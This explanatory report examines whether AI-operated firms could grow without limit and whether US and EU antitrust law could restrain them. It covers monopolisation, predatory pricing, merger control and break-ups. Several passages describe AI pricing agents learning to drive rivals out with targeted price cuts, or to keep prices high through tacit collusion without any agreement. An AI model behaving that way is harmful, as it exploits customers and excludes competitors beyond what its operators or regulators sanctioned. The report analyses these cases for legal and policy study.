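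The 100 agents in this experiment acted at random, so the concentration came from the rules of the market rather than from strategy. In a separate experiment, eight language models competed against two simple fixed strategies, and each could take at most three of the 16 jobs on offer per round. The most successful model won 15% of the market, compared with 10% under an equal split. The cap on jobs may partly explain why this lead was modest.

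Variety might protect real markets less than it did the simulated one, because an agent's reputation could carry over from one niche to the next. For example, clients who trust an agent with their bookkeeping might also trust it with payroll and tax.

### What company data show

So far, Imas and colleagues see no big effect of AI on market structure. They cite research by Kim and Koning and by Ewens and Giroud, which found that "AI-native" start-ups, those built around AI from the start, employ 25% fewer people than other start-ups of the same age. The shares of managers and entry-level workers among their staff are also about 15% lower. In other studies they cite, software developers with AI tools work in smaller groups, and one person with AI produces work as good as a two-person team's without it. Established firms that adopt AI seem to move people out of routine jobs without reducing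 total employment.

This fits the prediction that firms will shrink while agents are competent but poor at coordinating. It would also fit if start-ups were replacing employees with agents and ending up larger in total, counting both people and agents. The studies measure only the number of people, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

Revenue per employee also doesn't show whether a firm is growing. Suppose a company with 50 employees and $10 million in revenue replaces 40 of them with agents and keeps the same customers. Its revenue per employee rises from $200,000 to $1 million, though the company has not grown. A high figure shows that a firm employs few people for its revenue, which is useful for designing a human-staffing requirement, but it is not evidence that the firm has escaped the usual limits on size.

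### Are AI developers heading for monopoly?

AI-operated firms may rent their agents, so concentration among AI developers is a separate matter, and economists and lawyers disagree about it. The case for expecting concentration starts from the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. Suppose customers pay enough to cover $12 billion of training costs a year, which supports twelve developers if each spends $1 billion. If training costs tripled twice, to $9 billion per developer, while revenue stayed the same, there would be room for only one. Revenue has also been growing, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether it or training costs will grow faster.

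Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop". A developer with better models can use them to build its next model sooner, so a small lead might widen until nobody can catch up. But at the time of their paper, in November 2024, OpenAI's lead had shrunk. It had been well ahead a year earlier, and since then 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra were not entirely reassured, because many digital platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few companies came to dominate.

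Goldstein and Salib think AI is different because models are so cheap to imitate. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better model for just over $5 million, excluding its earlier research. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while each further improvement at the frontier takes a far larger increase in computing. A rival can therefore offer a nearly as good model six months later for a fraction of the price. Goldstein and Salib add that training costs are small compared with the market, estimating that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, against about $5 billion for running OpenAI's models and expected revenue of over $13 billion in 2025.

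Goldstein and Salib have the better argument about user data. Models now improve mainly through practice on problems with checkable answers, and Korinek and Vipra had already acknowledged that user data was not the main source of progress. The feedback loop is a more serious problem for Goldstein and Salib's view, and they do not answer it in any of their four main points. A six-month lag matters much more when AI is speeding up the research than when progress is slow. The Remote Labor Index results also suggest that "nearly as good" may not be good enough for whole projects. Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many as GPT-6 Astra, though this is a single comparison published by the winning model's developer.

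For AI-operated firms, equal access to the best models may matter more than the number of developers. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4. If a developer gave one insurance broker its best agents six months before anyone else, that broker could gain an advantage over its rivals even if many developers were competing.

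Goldstein and Salib also describe how developers could become very large without any market power. In their scenario for 2045, four developers each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6% of the world economy, while competition holds their profits to around 1% of revenue. Antitrust law might provide few grounds for intervening in such a market, but someone worried about political power, as Carvalho is, might object to a company that large whatever its profit margin.

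### Signs that firms are passing the human limit

Imas and colleagues want benchmarks that measure how output changes as identical copies of an agent are added, with each copy given the same amount of computing. The experiments that gave a team and a single agent the same total budget don't reflect how a firm grows, because a growing firm buys more computing as it adds agents. They also want statistics that count a firm's rented computing along with its employees and compare its spending on AI with its payroll.

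With such figures, a regulator could look at how many agents a firm needs per client as it grows. Suppose a bookkeeping firm goes from 1,000 agents to 2,000. If c is 0.68, the top of Ord's range, the firm can serve 60% more clients and needs 25% more agents per client. If c is 1.1, it can serve 114% more clients and needs 7% fewer agents per client. Total cost per client would be a less reliable guide, because it can fall in both cases as the firm spreads its fixed costs over more clients.

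A conglomerate would need a different test, since it might never hold more than a tenth of any market. The sign would be a firm that keeps entering unrelated industries and matches the specialists' costs in each, which most human-run conglomerates would struggle to do for long.

Rapid growth alone could be misleading, because a firm may be winning customers with better agents than its rivals can get, an advantage it loses once they can rent the same ones. The clearest evidence would be a firm that uses the same model as its competitors, grows far larger than them without buying any of them, and still needs less computing per client.

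## Can antitrust law act on a firm that grows without buying rivals?

An AI-operated firm that won a whole market by adding capacity and customers, without buying other firms, would probably break no American antitrust law. Merger control could not apply because there would be no merger. The main remaining law, Section 2 of the Sherman Act, makes it an offence to "monopolize" a market, but having a monopoly is not by itself an offence. European law reaches somewhat further. Governments have also created or considered powers to act where a firm has done nothing wrong, but some of these powers exempt efficient firms and others cover only acquisitions.

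### When winning a market is illegal

American courts use the test for illegal monopoly that the Supreme Court set in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966). The government must prove that a firm has monopoly power, and that it gained or kept that power wilfully rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the Court repeated this test and added that a lawful monopolist may charge monopoly prices, because the hope of high profits encourages firms to take risks and innovate. A bookkeeping firm that won all 100,000 clients with cheaper agents could therefore legally charge them $1,000 each, five times its cost.

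*Trinko* also limits a monopolist's duty to help its competitors. Verizon ran the local telephone network in New York, and a customer of AT&T complained that Verizon had filled rivals' orders late or not at all. The Court found no breach of Section 2. It left a narrow exception for a monopolist that ends a voluntary arrangement with a rival and gives up short-term profit to do so. Some lower courts had required monopolists to share an "essential facility", something that rivals need and cannot reproduce. That doctrine might have covered an indispensable AI model, but *Trinko* put it in doubt, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* points out.

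An AI developer that ran its own insurance business and had never sold its best agents to other insurers would thus face little risk under Section 2. An insurer that paid a developer to withhold its best agents from competing insurers would face much greater risk, because Section 2 covers contracts that shut out rivals.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945) is the closest an American court has come to condemning internal growth. Alcoa, as the company was known, was the only American producer of new aluminium. Between 1912 and 1934 it raised its output from under 42 million pounds a year to about 327 million. Judge Learned Hand ruled against Alcoa because nothing had compelled it "to keep doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field", though he also wrote that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". He did not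 accept Alcoa's profits of only about 10% a year as a defence.

An AI-operated firm that rented thousands of extra agents ahead of demand would be doing much what Alcoa did. The Alcoa decision still stands, but enforcers have backed away from it. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dismissed its own complaint against the chemical company DuPont. DuPont had a cheaper way of making a white pigment and was building enough capacity to capture most of the growth in demand. The FTC treated this expansion as legitimate competition, and a firm with cheaper agents could use the same defence.

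A conglomerate with a tenth of every market would not need a defence, because its share of each would be too small to count as a monopoly. Judge Learned Hand thought that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, doubted whether 60% or 64% was, and was certain that 33% was not.

### Crane's four assumptions

Crane argues in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* that AI and related technologies will eventually make most of this law obsolete, because it rests on four assumptions that will stop being true.

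One argument for competitive markets is that they produce information nobody could gather otherwise. Prices show what people want, and rivalry shows which firms are efficient. Crane expects AI to discover both directly. Disney has filmed the faces of audiences in a 400-seat test cinema to predict which films would succeed, and Amazon has patented a method of shipping goods before customers order them. A giant firm could monitor its own divisions instead of comparing them with outside suppliers. That would answer Gwern's worry about firms that have no outside prices to learn from, but Crane's examples don't show that AI can replace those prices. Disney's cameras can show that an audience enjoyed a film, but not whether the money would have been better spent on something else.

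Competition is also supposed to give firms a reason to serve their customers well. Courts cannot read a manager's mind, so they judge what a firm does and rely on rivals to keep it efficient. Crane thinks regulators could read an AI's goals, even though they could not follow its reasoning. They could then check directly whether a firm's AI had a socially useful goal, which Crane thinks would make competition unnecessary.

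The third assumption is that an economy of many firms is possible at a tolerable cost. In Crane's view, breaking up Standard Oil and AT&T sacrificed little efficiency because their economies of scale ran out fairly early, but AI's may not. Ordering an AI-driven firm to stay small would then be like "telling an elephant to stop growing", and voters who accept slightly higher prices to protect small businesses might refuse to give up lifesaving medicines. This assumption matters most for internal growth, and it has held up so far, at least for work that agents have to do in teams.

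Finally, antitrust relies on enforcers to catch misconduct. Crane cites estimates that they detect fewer than 20% of cartels even now, and AI pricing systems can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Jonathan Baker has proposed that courts presume an agreement when firms compete in several markets, set prices by algorithm, can quickly match each other's price cuts and face little threat from new competitors. This rule could help against ten conglomerates that each held a tenth of every market, but not against a single monopolist, which has nobody to collude with. Crane expects the rule to fail once firms tell an AI to maximise profit and leave the method to it.

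Crane does not expect antitrust to collapse soon, because businesses adopt new technology slowly and laws often outlive their original purpose. Merger control in particular may remain useful for decades.

### An ice-cream machine that drives rivals away

Crane illustrates the fourth assumption with an automated ice-cream machine beside a beach. Its owner tells the AI to maximise profit but never to charge less than marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more ice cream. The AI learns to cut its price to just above marginal cost whenever another vendor appears. The other vendors notice the pattern and stop coming.

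Suppose an ice cream costs $1 to supply and the machine normally sells 200 a day at $4, for a daily profit of $600. A human vendor also pays $1 for each ice cream and needs to earn $150 a day to make the trip worthwhile. When the vendor arrives, the machine cuts its price to $1.05. Even if the vendor matched that price and made all 200 sales, they would earn only $10 that day. The vendor leaves, and the machine raises its price back to $4.

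Predatory pricing means cutting prices to drive out rivals and then raising prices again. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to prove that the firm's price was below an appropriate measure of its cost and that the firm had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses through higher prices later. A case against the ice-cream machine would fail on the first requirement because its $1.05 price is above its $1 cost, even though it recoups what it gave up within a day.

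The Court adopted this rule because low prices benefit buyers, and a price above cost that drives out a rival often shows only that the rival is less efficient. It also reasoned that judges cannot reliably identify harmful price cuts, and that trying to do so might discourage useful ones. Hemphill and Weiser, in *Bringing Reality to the Law of Predatory Pricing*, report that predatory pricing claims have since fallen into disuse, largely because of *Brooke Group*.

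Crane goes further and argues that the machine's pricing is not predatory in any conventional sense, since the AI is maximising profit rather than sacrificing it. Whether it is sacrificing profit depends on the period considered. If the machine had charged $3 and split the 200 customers with the vendor, it would have made $200 that day. By charging $1.05, it made $10 at most and gave up the other $190 to get its monopoly back. That is a sacrifice of profit in the ordinary sense, and the pricing avoids a predation claim only because it stayed above cost.

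Human managers have used the same gap. In the 1990s, American Airlines cut fares and added flights on routes from Dallas when low-cost airlines entered, then undid these changes after they left. The Justice Department sued, but lost in 2003 because it could not show that the fares were below cost. An AI could do this far more thoroughly by watching every market at once and changing prices within seconds.

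The economist Aaron Edlin has proposed a rule that doesn't require any knowledge of the AI's reasoning. If a newcomer undercuts a monopolist by 20%, the monopolist may not change its prices for 12 to 18 months. If a vendor on the beach charged $3.20, the machine would have to keep its price at $4 for at least a year. Crane, who cites the proposal, thinks that making firms follow unprofitable strategies would mean reinventing antitrust law almost entirely. Edlin's rule also doesn't help a newcomer that cannot undercut the monopolist, such as a small bookkeeper with costs of $1,100 per client facing a rival that charges $1,000.

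### Why low marginal costs widen the gap

The parties in *Brooke Group* agreed to measure cost by average variable cost, which leaves out fixed costs, the expenses that stay the same however much a firm sells. The Court did not decide whether that was the right measure. The AI-operated bookkeeper's variable cost is the $100 of computing per client. Including the fixed cost of its $10 million system brings the total to $200 per client if it serves the whole market.

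By that measure, the bookkeeper could lawfully charge $101 and lose $9.9 million a year. No newcomer could come close to matching that price. Once potential rivals had given up, the firm could charge $1,000 and make $80 million a year. If computing costs fell to $1 per client, the lowest lawful price would drop from half of the firm's total cost per client to about 1% of it.

Courts could include fixed costs in the test, but they would have to divide them between products. If the same $10 million system also ran a payroll service, there would be no single correct way to split its cost between payroll and bookkeeping. Crane expects this problem to become far worse when one AI system supports hundreds or thousands of products.

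But marginal costs may not fall as close to zero as Crane expects. Goldstein and Salib estimate that OpenAI spent several times as much on running its models in 2025 as on training GPT-5. A firm that rents its agents has a variable cost for every hour they work, so more of its price cuts would count as below cost under the *Brooke Group* test. Fewer would count for a developer that runs its own businesses on chips it has already bought, because the extra cost of another task is then mostly electricity.

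### Can a court read an AI's goals?

Crane's claim that an AI's goals are easy to read suits simple pricing programs better than the agents that would run a company. A programmer writes an explicit objective for a pricing program. A language model first learns to predict text and then practises on tasks that people or other programs grade. This training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model but doesn't produce a written statement of its goals. The operator then adds instructions in ordinary language, which the model may follow badly. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend* was told to make a profit but sold metal cubes at a loss.

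Crane's own evidence suggests that a pricing program's goal does not reveal how it will set prices. In research Crane cites, programs that learn only from the prices they have tried tend to settle on monopoly prices, while those that also consider what other prices would have earned tend to settle on competitive ones. Both kinds try to maximise profit, so a regulator who read only their goals could not tell them apart. Crane concedes in a footnote that knowing an AI's objective does not make its behaviour easy to predict.

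Even being able to read an AI's goal would not help much in a Section 2 case, because the goal would usually be to maximise profit, which is lawful and which most human managers share.

An AI agent could be easier to investigate than a human executive because a court could run experiments on a copy of it. The court could obtain the agent's instructions and messages, then run the copy in a simulated market with and without a new competitor. If the copy slashed prices only when the competitor appeared, the court would have evidence of how the firm responds to new competitors, even without understanding why. The value of that evidence would depend on whether the copy behaves in the simulation as the agent does in the real market.

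### What European law adds

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Dominance itself is lawful, as in the United States, but the EU sets a lower threshold for it. The Court of Justice normally presumes that a firm with half of a market is dominant. Article 102 also covers unfairly high prices, so the European Commission could in principle challenge a bookkeeper that charged $1,000 for a service costing $200. Such cases are rare, partly because the Commission has to work out a fair price.

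European rules would also prohibit some price cuts that are lawful under *Brooke Group*. In *AKZO* (1991) the Court of Justice treated a dominant firm's prices as abusive if they were below average variable cost. Prices between average variable cost and average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Under later rulings, the Commission does not have to prove recoupment. The bookkeeper's price of $101 is between its variable cost of $100 and its total cost of $200, so the Commission could act if it proved such a plan. An AI's opaque reasoning might make that difficult. A price of $250 would normally be lawful, even though a newcomer would need to charge $1,100.

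The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 works differently. It sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", companies that run important digital platforms, and the Commission does not have to prove dominance or abuse. A company normally qualifies if it has:

- annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, or a market value of at least €75 billion
- a listed type of service, such as a search engine, app store or social network, in at least three member states
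- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU.

Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals' or use their business customers' private data to compete with those customers. The Commission can fine gatekeepers up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and can order a breakup if they repeatedly violate the rules.

Most AI-operated firms would fall outside the Act because they would sell their own services instead of connecting other buyers and sellers. The bookkeeper could serve every business in Europe without becoming a gatekeeper. Klein and Wieczorek predict "massive orchestrators" that would pass tasks to millions of specialised agents, and these might qualify as online intermediaries. The Act would then restrict how they treated their suppliers, but it would not stop them from growing.

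### How long the cases take

Recent American antitrust cases against Google and Meta took three and a half to five years to reach either a remedy or a government loss in the trial court.

| Case | Complaint | Ruling on liability | Ruling on remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | August 2024: Google broke the law | September 2025: no breakup | 4 years 10 months |
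| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025: Google broke the law | September 2026: no breakup | 3 years 8 months |
| Meta, social networks | December 2020 | November 2025: Meta won | None | 4 years 11 months |

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Mehta ordered Google to share some data with rivals and banned exclusive contracts, but allowed the payments to continue and refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing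 that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The earliest hearing date the parties requested is 9 December, more than six years after the complaint, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to open up its technology but refused to make it sell any of its advertising businesses. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department may still appeal. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges have found Google guilty and left it with its "competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. But he acknowledges that Google originally won the search market with a better product, and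 neither case challenged that success.

The FTC's case against Meta concerned the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, so it did not test internal growth, but it showed how delay can defeat a claim. Judge James Boasberg required the FTC to prove that Meta still had a monopoly in 2025, and ruled that the FTC had not done so because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Meta told the appeals court that posts by friends have become less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% on Instagram, according to a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). In October the FTC was still asking that court to reinstate the lawsuit, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

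Enforcers are therefore "0-3" in trying to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. Long antitrust cases are not new. The government sued Alcoa in April 1937, and in a 1957 opinion, also called *United States v. Aluminum Company of America*, a district court said the litigation had lasted more than twenty years.

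An AI-operated firm might grow much faster than courts decide such cases. Suppose the bookkeeper starts with 10% of its market and doubles its share every year. Suppose also that the government sues when the firm's share reaches 40%, which would be early by American standards. The firm would have 80% a year later. By the end of a five-year case, it could have held the whole market for more than three years.

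### Powers that need no wrongdoing

A regulator could act sooner, and against a wider range of firms, if it did not have to prove misconduct. American reformers proposed such powers in the 1960s and 1970s, and Britain and Germany have adopted versions of them.

| Power | Trigger | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated Industries Act (US, proposed 1968) | Up to four firms hold 70% of a large industry for several years | Cutting firms with more than 15% of the market to 12% or less |
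| Industrial Reorganization Act (US, proposed 1972) | Persistently high profits, no price competition for three years, or up to four firms with half of a market | Reorganising or breaking up firms |
| Market investigations (UK, since 2002) | Features of a market that harm competition | Any suitable remedy, including forced sales |
| Competition remedies (Germany, since 2023) | Serious and lasting disruption of competition, found through an inquiry into the industry | Changes to contracts or access, with forced sales as a last resort |

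A White House task force led by the law professor Phil Neal drafted the 1968 proposal, and Senator Philip Hart introduced the 1972 bill. Congress passed neither. Both would have applied to firms that grew without buying rivals, except where a breakup would sacrifice substantial economies of scale. The bookkeeper could probably have claimed this exception, because splitting it into ten equal firms, each with its own system, would raise the cost per client from $200 to $1,100. The proposals suited industries whose largest firms were bigger than efficiency required, but an AI-operated firm that did work better at enormous size would have had the strongest defence against them.

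British market investigations have no automatic exception of this kind, though the regulator has to weigh lost efficiency when it chooses a remedy. The best-known investigation was of BAA, which owned seven British airports, including London's three largest. The government had privatised BAA as a single company in 1987. In 2009 the Competition Commission ordered it to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two main Scottish airports. BAA had not broken the law, but the Commission concluded that separate owners would compete for airlines and passengers.

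This power could therefore be used against an AI-operated firm that took over a market by offering a better service, but the process could take years. BAA challenged the decision in court and did not complete the sale of Stansted until 2013, six years after the investigation began. Airports are also unusually easy to separate, because each already has its own runways, staff and customers.

The German power could also apply to internal growth, but only if competition law's ordinary tools seemed unlikely to solve the problem. The competition authority can order dominant firms to sell parts of their business, and also firms with "paramount significance for competition across markets", a category that Germany created in 2021 for the largest digital companies. A conglomerate in that category could face such an order without dominating a particular market, but it would have to run platforms or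 networks on a significant scale to qualify, and the authority would still need to find a serious disruption of competition. A firm with a tenth of every market and nine healthy rivals in each might not cause such a disruption.

### Fixed caps on size

A fixed cap avoids arguments about conduct, efficiency and harm, because a regulator only has to measure a firm's share. In the best-known American example, a 1994 law bars a bank from buying a bank in another state if it would then hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, with exceptions for rescues of failing banks. The cap restricts only purchases, so a bank may pass 10% by attracting more customers, and JPMorgan Chase is well above the limit. An identical rule for AI-operated firms would not limit a firm that grows without buying rivals, such as the bookkeeper.

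A cap on market share that counted internal growth would limit such a firm, but it would also raise costs. Suppose no bookkeeper may serve more than 30% of the market. Four firms with 25,000 clients each would have costs of $500 per client, compared with $200 for a single firm serving all 100,000. Clients could still be better off, because the single firm would charge $1,000, while competition might push the four firms' prices down towards $500. But a firm that has reached the cap gains nothing by cutting prices, since it cannot take more clients. If three firms reached it, the last 10,000 businesses could turn only to the fourth, whose costs would be $1,100 per client. A cap low enough to leave room for many firms would reduce this danger but raise costs further.

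For a conglomerate, the cap would have to apply to its share of the whole economy, such as a limit on its revenue of 1% of national output. That would stop it from taking a tenth of every market, even if it competed fairly. The regulator would need to count companies the conglomerate controlled through the ownership chains Carvalho describes. It would also have to decide whether to count independent companies that ran on the conglomerate's agents, followed its instructions and paid it most of their profits.

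## Would blocking mergers or breaking up firms restore competition?

Blocking mergers would do little to limit an AI-operated firm that can grow by copying its own agents. Breaking up the firm would do more, and might cost less than splitting a company staffed by people, because each successor could keep a complete copy of the workforce. But successors that run the same AI may not compete very hard. In experiments, AI agents often learn to keep prices high without agreeing to do so, and American law mostly allows that.

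### How merger control works

In the United States, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department of most deals worth more than $133.9 million, the threshold for 2026, and then usually wait 30 days before closing. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits a merger if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" allows the agencies to challenge a merger before it has done any harm, but they have to convince a court if the companies won't give up the deal.

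The European Commission (2026) asks whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition in the EU. If it would, the companies can offer to change the deal, and the Commission can prohibit it if the changes are inadequate. The Commission has approved over 99% of past mergers, according to *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

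On 7 December 2026 the European Commission adopted new guidelines for mergers notified after 1 January 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that they explain when a merger that makes a company larger may be good for competition. The law firm Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* predicted fewer hurdles for deals that companies can present as helping Europe compete with global rivals.

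American and European regulators use the HHI as a first screen. The American thresholds below come from the 2023 guidelines, which the Trump administration kept in force in 2025. The European thresholds come from the European Commission's April 2026 draft of its *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004*.

| | United States | EU draft |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concentrated market | HHI above 1,800 | HHI above 2,000 |
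| Merger looks harmful | HHI ends above 1,800, or the merged firm's share above 30%, and the HHI rises by more than 100 | Merged firm has 40% or more, or HHI ends above 2,000, with more than a negligible rise |
| Merger looks harmless | No fixed threshold | Merged firm has under 25%; or under 50% with a rise below 150; or HHI ends below 1,000; or HHI ends between 1,000 and 2,000 with a rise below 250 |

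None of these thresholds decides a case on its own. Crowell & Moring's *A New Playbook For M&A In The EU* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, advises companies to treat them as a first check because other evidence can still suggest harm.

Neither authority would worry about a merger between two of the ten equal bookkeepers. But if the AI-operated bookkeeper had grown to 55% and wanted to buy one of its 5% rivals, the purchase would raise the HHI by 550, to 3,800, and both authorities would treat it as suspect. Yet the firm's growth from 10% to 55% had already raised the index by 2,250, and nobody had to approve it. Under the European Commission draft, firms may acquire market power legitimately through internal growth, but the Commission must look closely at market power that comes from a merger.

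The American agencies can challenge mergers of any size, but they might not hear about the purchase. A bookkeeping firm with 5,000 clients paying $1,000 a year each takes in $5 million a year, so its price would probably be far below the threshold at which merging firms must notify the agencies.

### Why merger law might outlast the rest of antitrust

Crane expects merger control to outlast antitrust's other tools because mergers are always deliberate. An AI might learn to avoid competition without being told to, and a firm might dominate a market simply by being better, but two companies that want to merge have to sign a contract and, if the deal is large enough, ask permission. Crane predicts that agencies will use merger control more as their other powers weaken.

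He also thinks it will eventually fail, because firms that can keep growing without limit do not need to merge, and smaller competitors will leave the market on their own. Merger law might then be little more than "a standing injunction" that stops the last few giants from combining.

Blocking a merger might achieve little in the bookkeeper example. If the firm has 40% of the market and doubles its share every year, preventing it from buying a rival with 5% would delay it by about two months, the time it would take to reach 45% on its own.

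Human companies often buy rivals to get experienced teams that would take years to build. An AI-operated firm has less need to do this, since it can copy the teams it already has. It would still want to buy assets it cannot copy, such as patents, mines, airport landing slots and long-term customer contracts. Merger control should therefore remain more useful in industries that depend on such assets than in bookkeeping.

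### Mergers between different industries

In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai suggested that the Clayton Act might not apply when monopolies in different industries merge. Each market would have one seller before and after the merger, so technically the merger would not reduce competition. Rohin Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would be enough to stop such mergers, but wanted to ask a lawyer.

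The case law mostly supports Dai. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the conglomerate ITT over several acquisitions, including the fire-sprinkler maker Grinnell. It argued in part that such mergers were concentrating the whole economy. A federal court in Connecticut rejected that argument in 1970, because the Clayton Act concerns competition in particular markets and only Congress could extend it. ITT later sold some businesses under a settlement, but the government never won a ruling that a merger is illegal because it makes a company too large overall.

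American courts have blocked mergers between companies in neighbouring markets. In *FTC v. Procter & Gamble Co.* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld an order undoing Procter & Gamble's purchase of Clorox, the leading maker of household bleach. Procter & Gamble sold no bleach, but it was the company most likely to start selling it, and its advertising budget might have deterred smaller rivals. The 2023 guidelines say a merger may be illegal if it entrenches a dominant position or extends it into another market.

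Under the European Commission draft, a merger can entrench a firm's position only if the firm already dominates a market and the assets it buys are related to that market and important for competing there. In 2023 the Commission used similar reasoning to stop Booking, the dominant hotel website, from buying the flight agency eTraveli, which would have brought it more hotel customers. The draft says that assets with "no plausible connection" to the dominant firm's market cannot strengthen its position there, so a dominant bookkeeping firm could have trouble buying a payroll company but would not have the same trouble buying a shoemaker.

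AI may make more industries count as related. If one system can serve both insurance and housebuilding, as Crane imagines, an insurer that buys a housebuilder may gain something that helps it stay dominant in insurance. But a conglomerate with a tenth of every market does not meet the first condition, because it dominates none of them. If it enters a new market by buying a firm with a 10% share, the HHI there does not change.

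Two other doctrines might reach such a conglomerate. The first protects potential competition. An AI-operated firm that can enter any industry cheaply is a potential competitor in all of them, so each time it enters by acquisition, the market loses a possible new competitor. American courts require strong proof that the buyer would otherwise have entered on its own. In 2023 a judge let Meta buy Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app, because the FTC had not shown that Meta would probably have built its own app, even though Meta had the money and engineers to do so. An AI firm's plans might be easier to prove from its agents' records. But if twenty AI firms could all enter the same market, losing one would barely reduce potential competition.

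The other doctrine is that firms that compete with each other in many markets may avoid cutting prices in one for fear that their rivals will retaliate in another. The draft lists this as a reason to worry about a merger that makes a firm's range of businesses more like its rivals'. The doctrine might allow the Commission to stop the later mergers in a series that was creating ten similar conglomerates, though probably not the first few.

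### Deals that avoid buying the company

A company can also get most of what a merger would bring by licensing a rival's technology and hiring its staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI developer Inflection, along with most of Inflection's employees. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company.

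Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger under British law because Microsoft had acquired a team and its know-how. It cleared the deal in September 2024 after finding that Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for an automatic EU review. Several member states had asked the Commission to review it anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled in another case that countries could not refer deals they lacked the power to review themselves.

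These deals have since become much larger. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and to hire its chief executive and other senior staff, reportedly for $20 billion. The licence was non-exclusive and Groq remained nominally independent. The following month the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using such arrangements to avoid merger review. Several European countries can now "call in" deals below the usual notification thresholds, and the European Commission and national authorities have issued a joint statement on how to use these powers.

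An AI-operated firm would have few staff to hire, so the deal might consist of a licence alone. This could be less harmful than hiring a rival's staff, because a firm that licenses its agents to a rival can keep using its own copies, whereas Inflection lost the engineers who went to Microsoft. Competition could even increase if the rival's agents were worse before. The danger is a licence that forbids the seller to use the agents itself, or pays it to leave the market. Regulators should therefore focus more on what the seller still has after the deal than on what the buyer has received.

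### Splitting a workforce made of software

A break-up could undo dominance that came from internal growth, if a court or regulator had the power to order one, but courts have found firms that grew this way hard to divide. In 2001 an American appeals court overturned an order to split Microsoft in two, and told the trial judge to consider whether Microsoft was a single unified company. Most earlier break-ups had involved companies that grew through mergers, which a court could separate along the old boundaries, but an AI-operated firm that grew by copying agents would have no such boundaries.

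Breaking up an AI-operated firm might disrupt its work less than breaking up a human one. Suppose a court splits a company of 100 people into two companies of 50. The split separates 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs of coworkers, so about half of the working relationships disappear. If the 100 workers are AI agents, each successor can have a copy of all 100, with the same memories and working habits. The court would only have to divide what it could not copy, such as clients, contracts, chips and the brand.

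The successors would still lose economies of scale. Splitting the bookkeeper into two firms, each with 50,000 clients and its own system, raises the cost per client from $200 to $300, which is far less than it would be with ten successors. Clients who had been paying $1,000 would gain if the two firms competed.

But the split might not last. If one successor wins 10,000 clients from the other, its cost falls to $267 per client while its rival's rises to $350. It can then undercut the rival and win more clients, until one firm again has the whole market. The court would have to limit the firms' growth or split the winner again every few years. The court could instead let both successors use one jointly funded system. This would keep costs near $200 and remove the larger firm's advantage, but it would also make the two firms even more alike.

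The successors would probably have the same owners at first, too. Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in each of the new companies when the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. An investor who owns equal parts of two rivals gains nothing when one takes business from the other. Crowell & Moring note that, for mergers, the EU's draft lists common ownership among the things that can weaken competition. A break-up order could require large shareholders to choose one successor and sell their shares in the other.

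### Do AI sellers compete?

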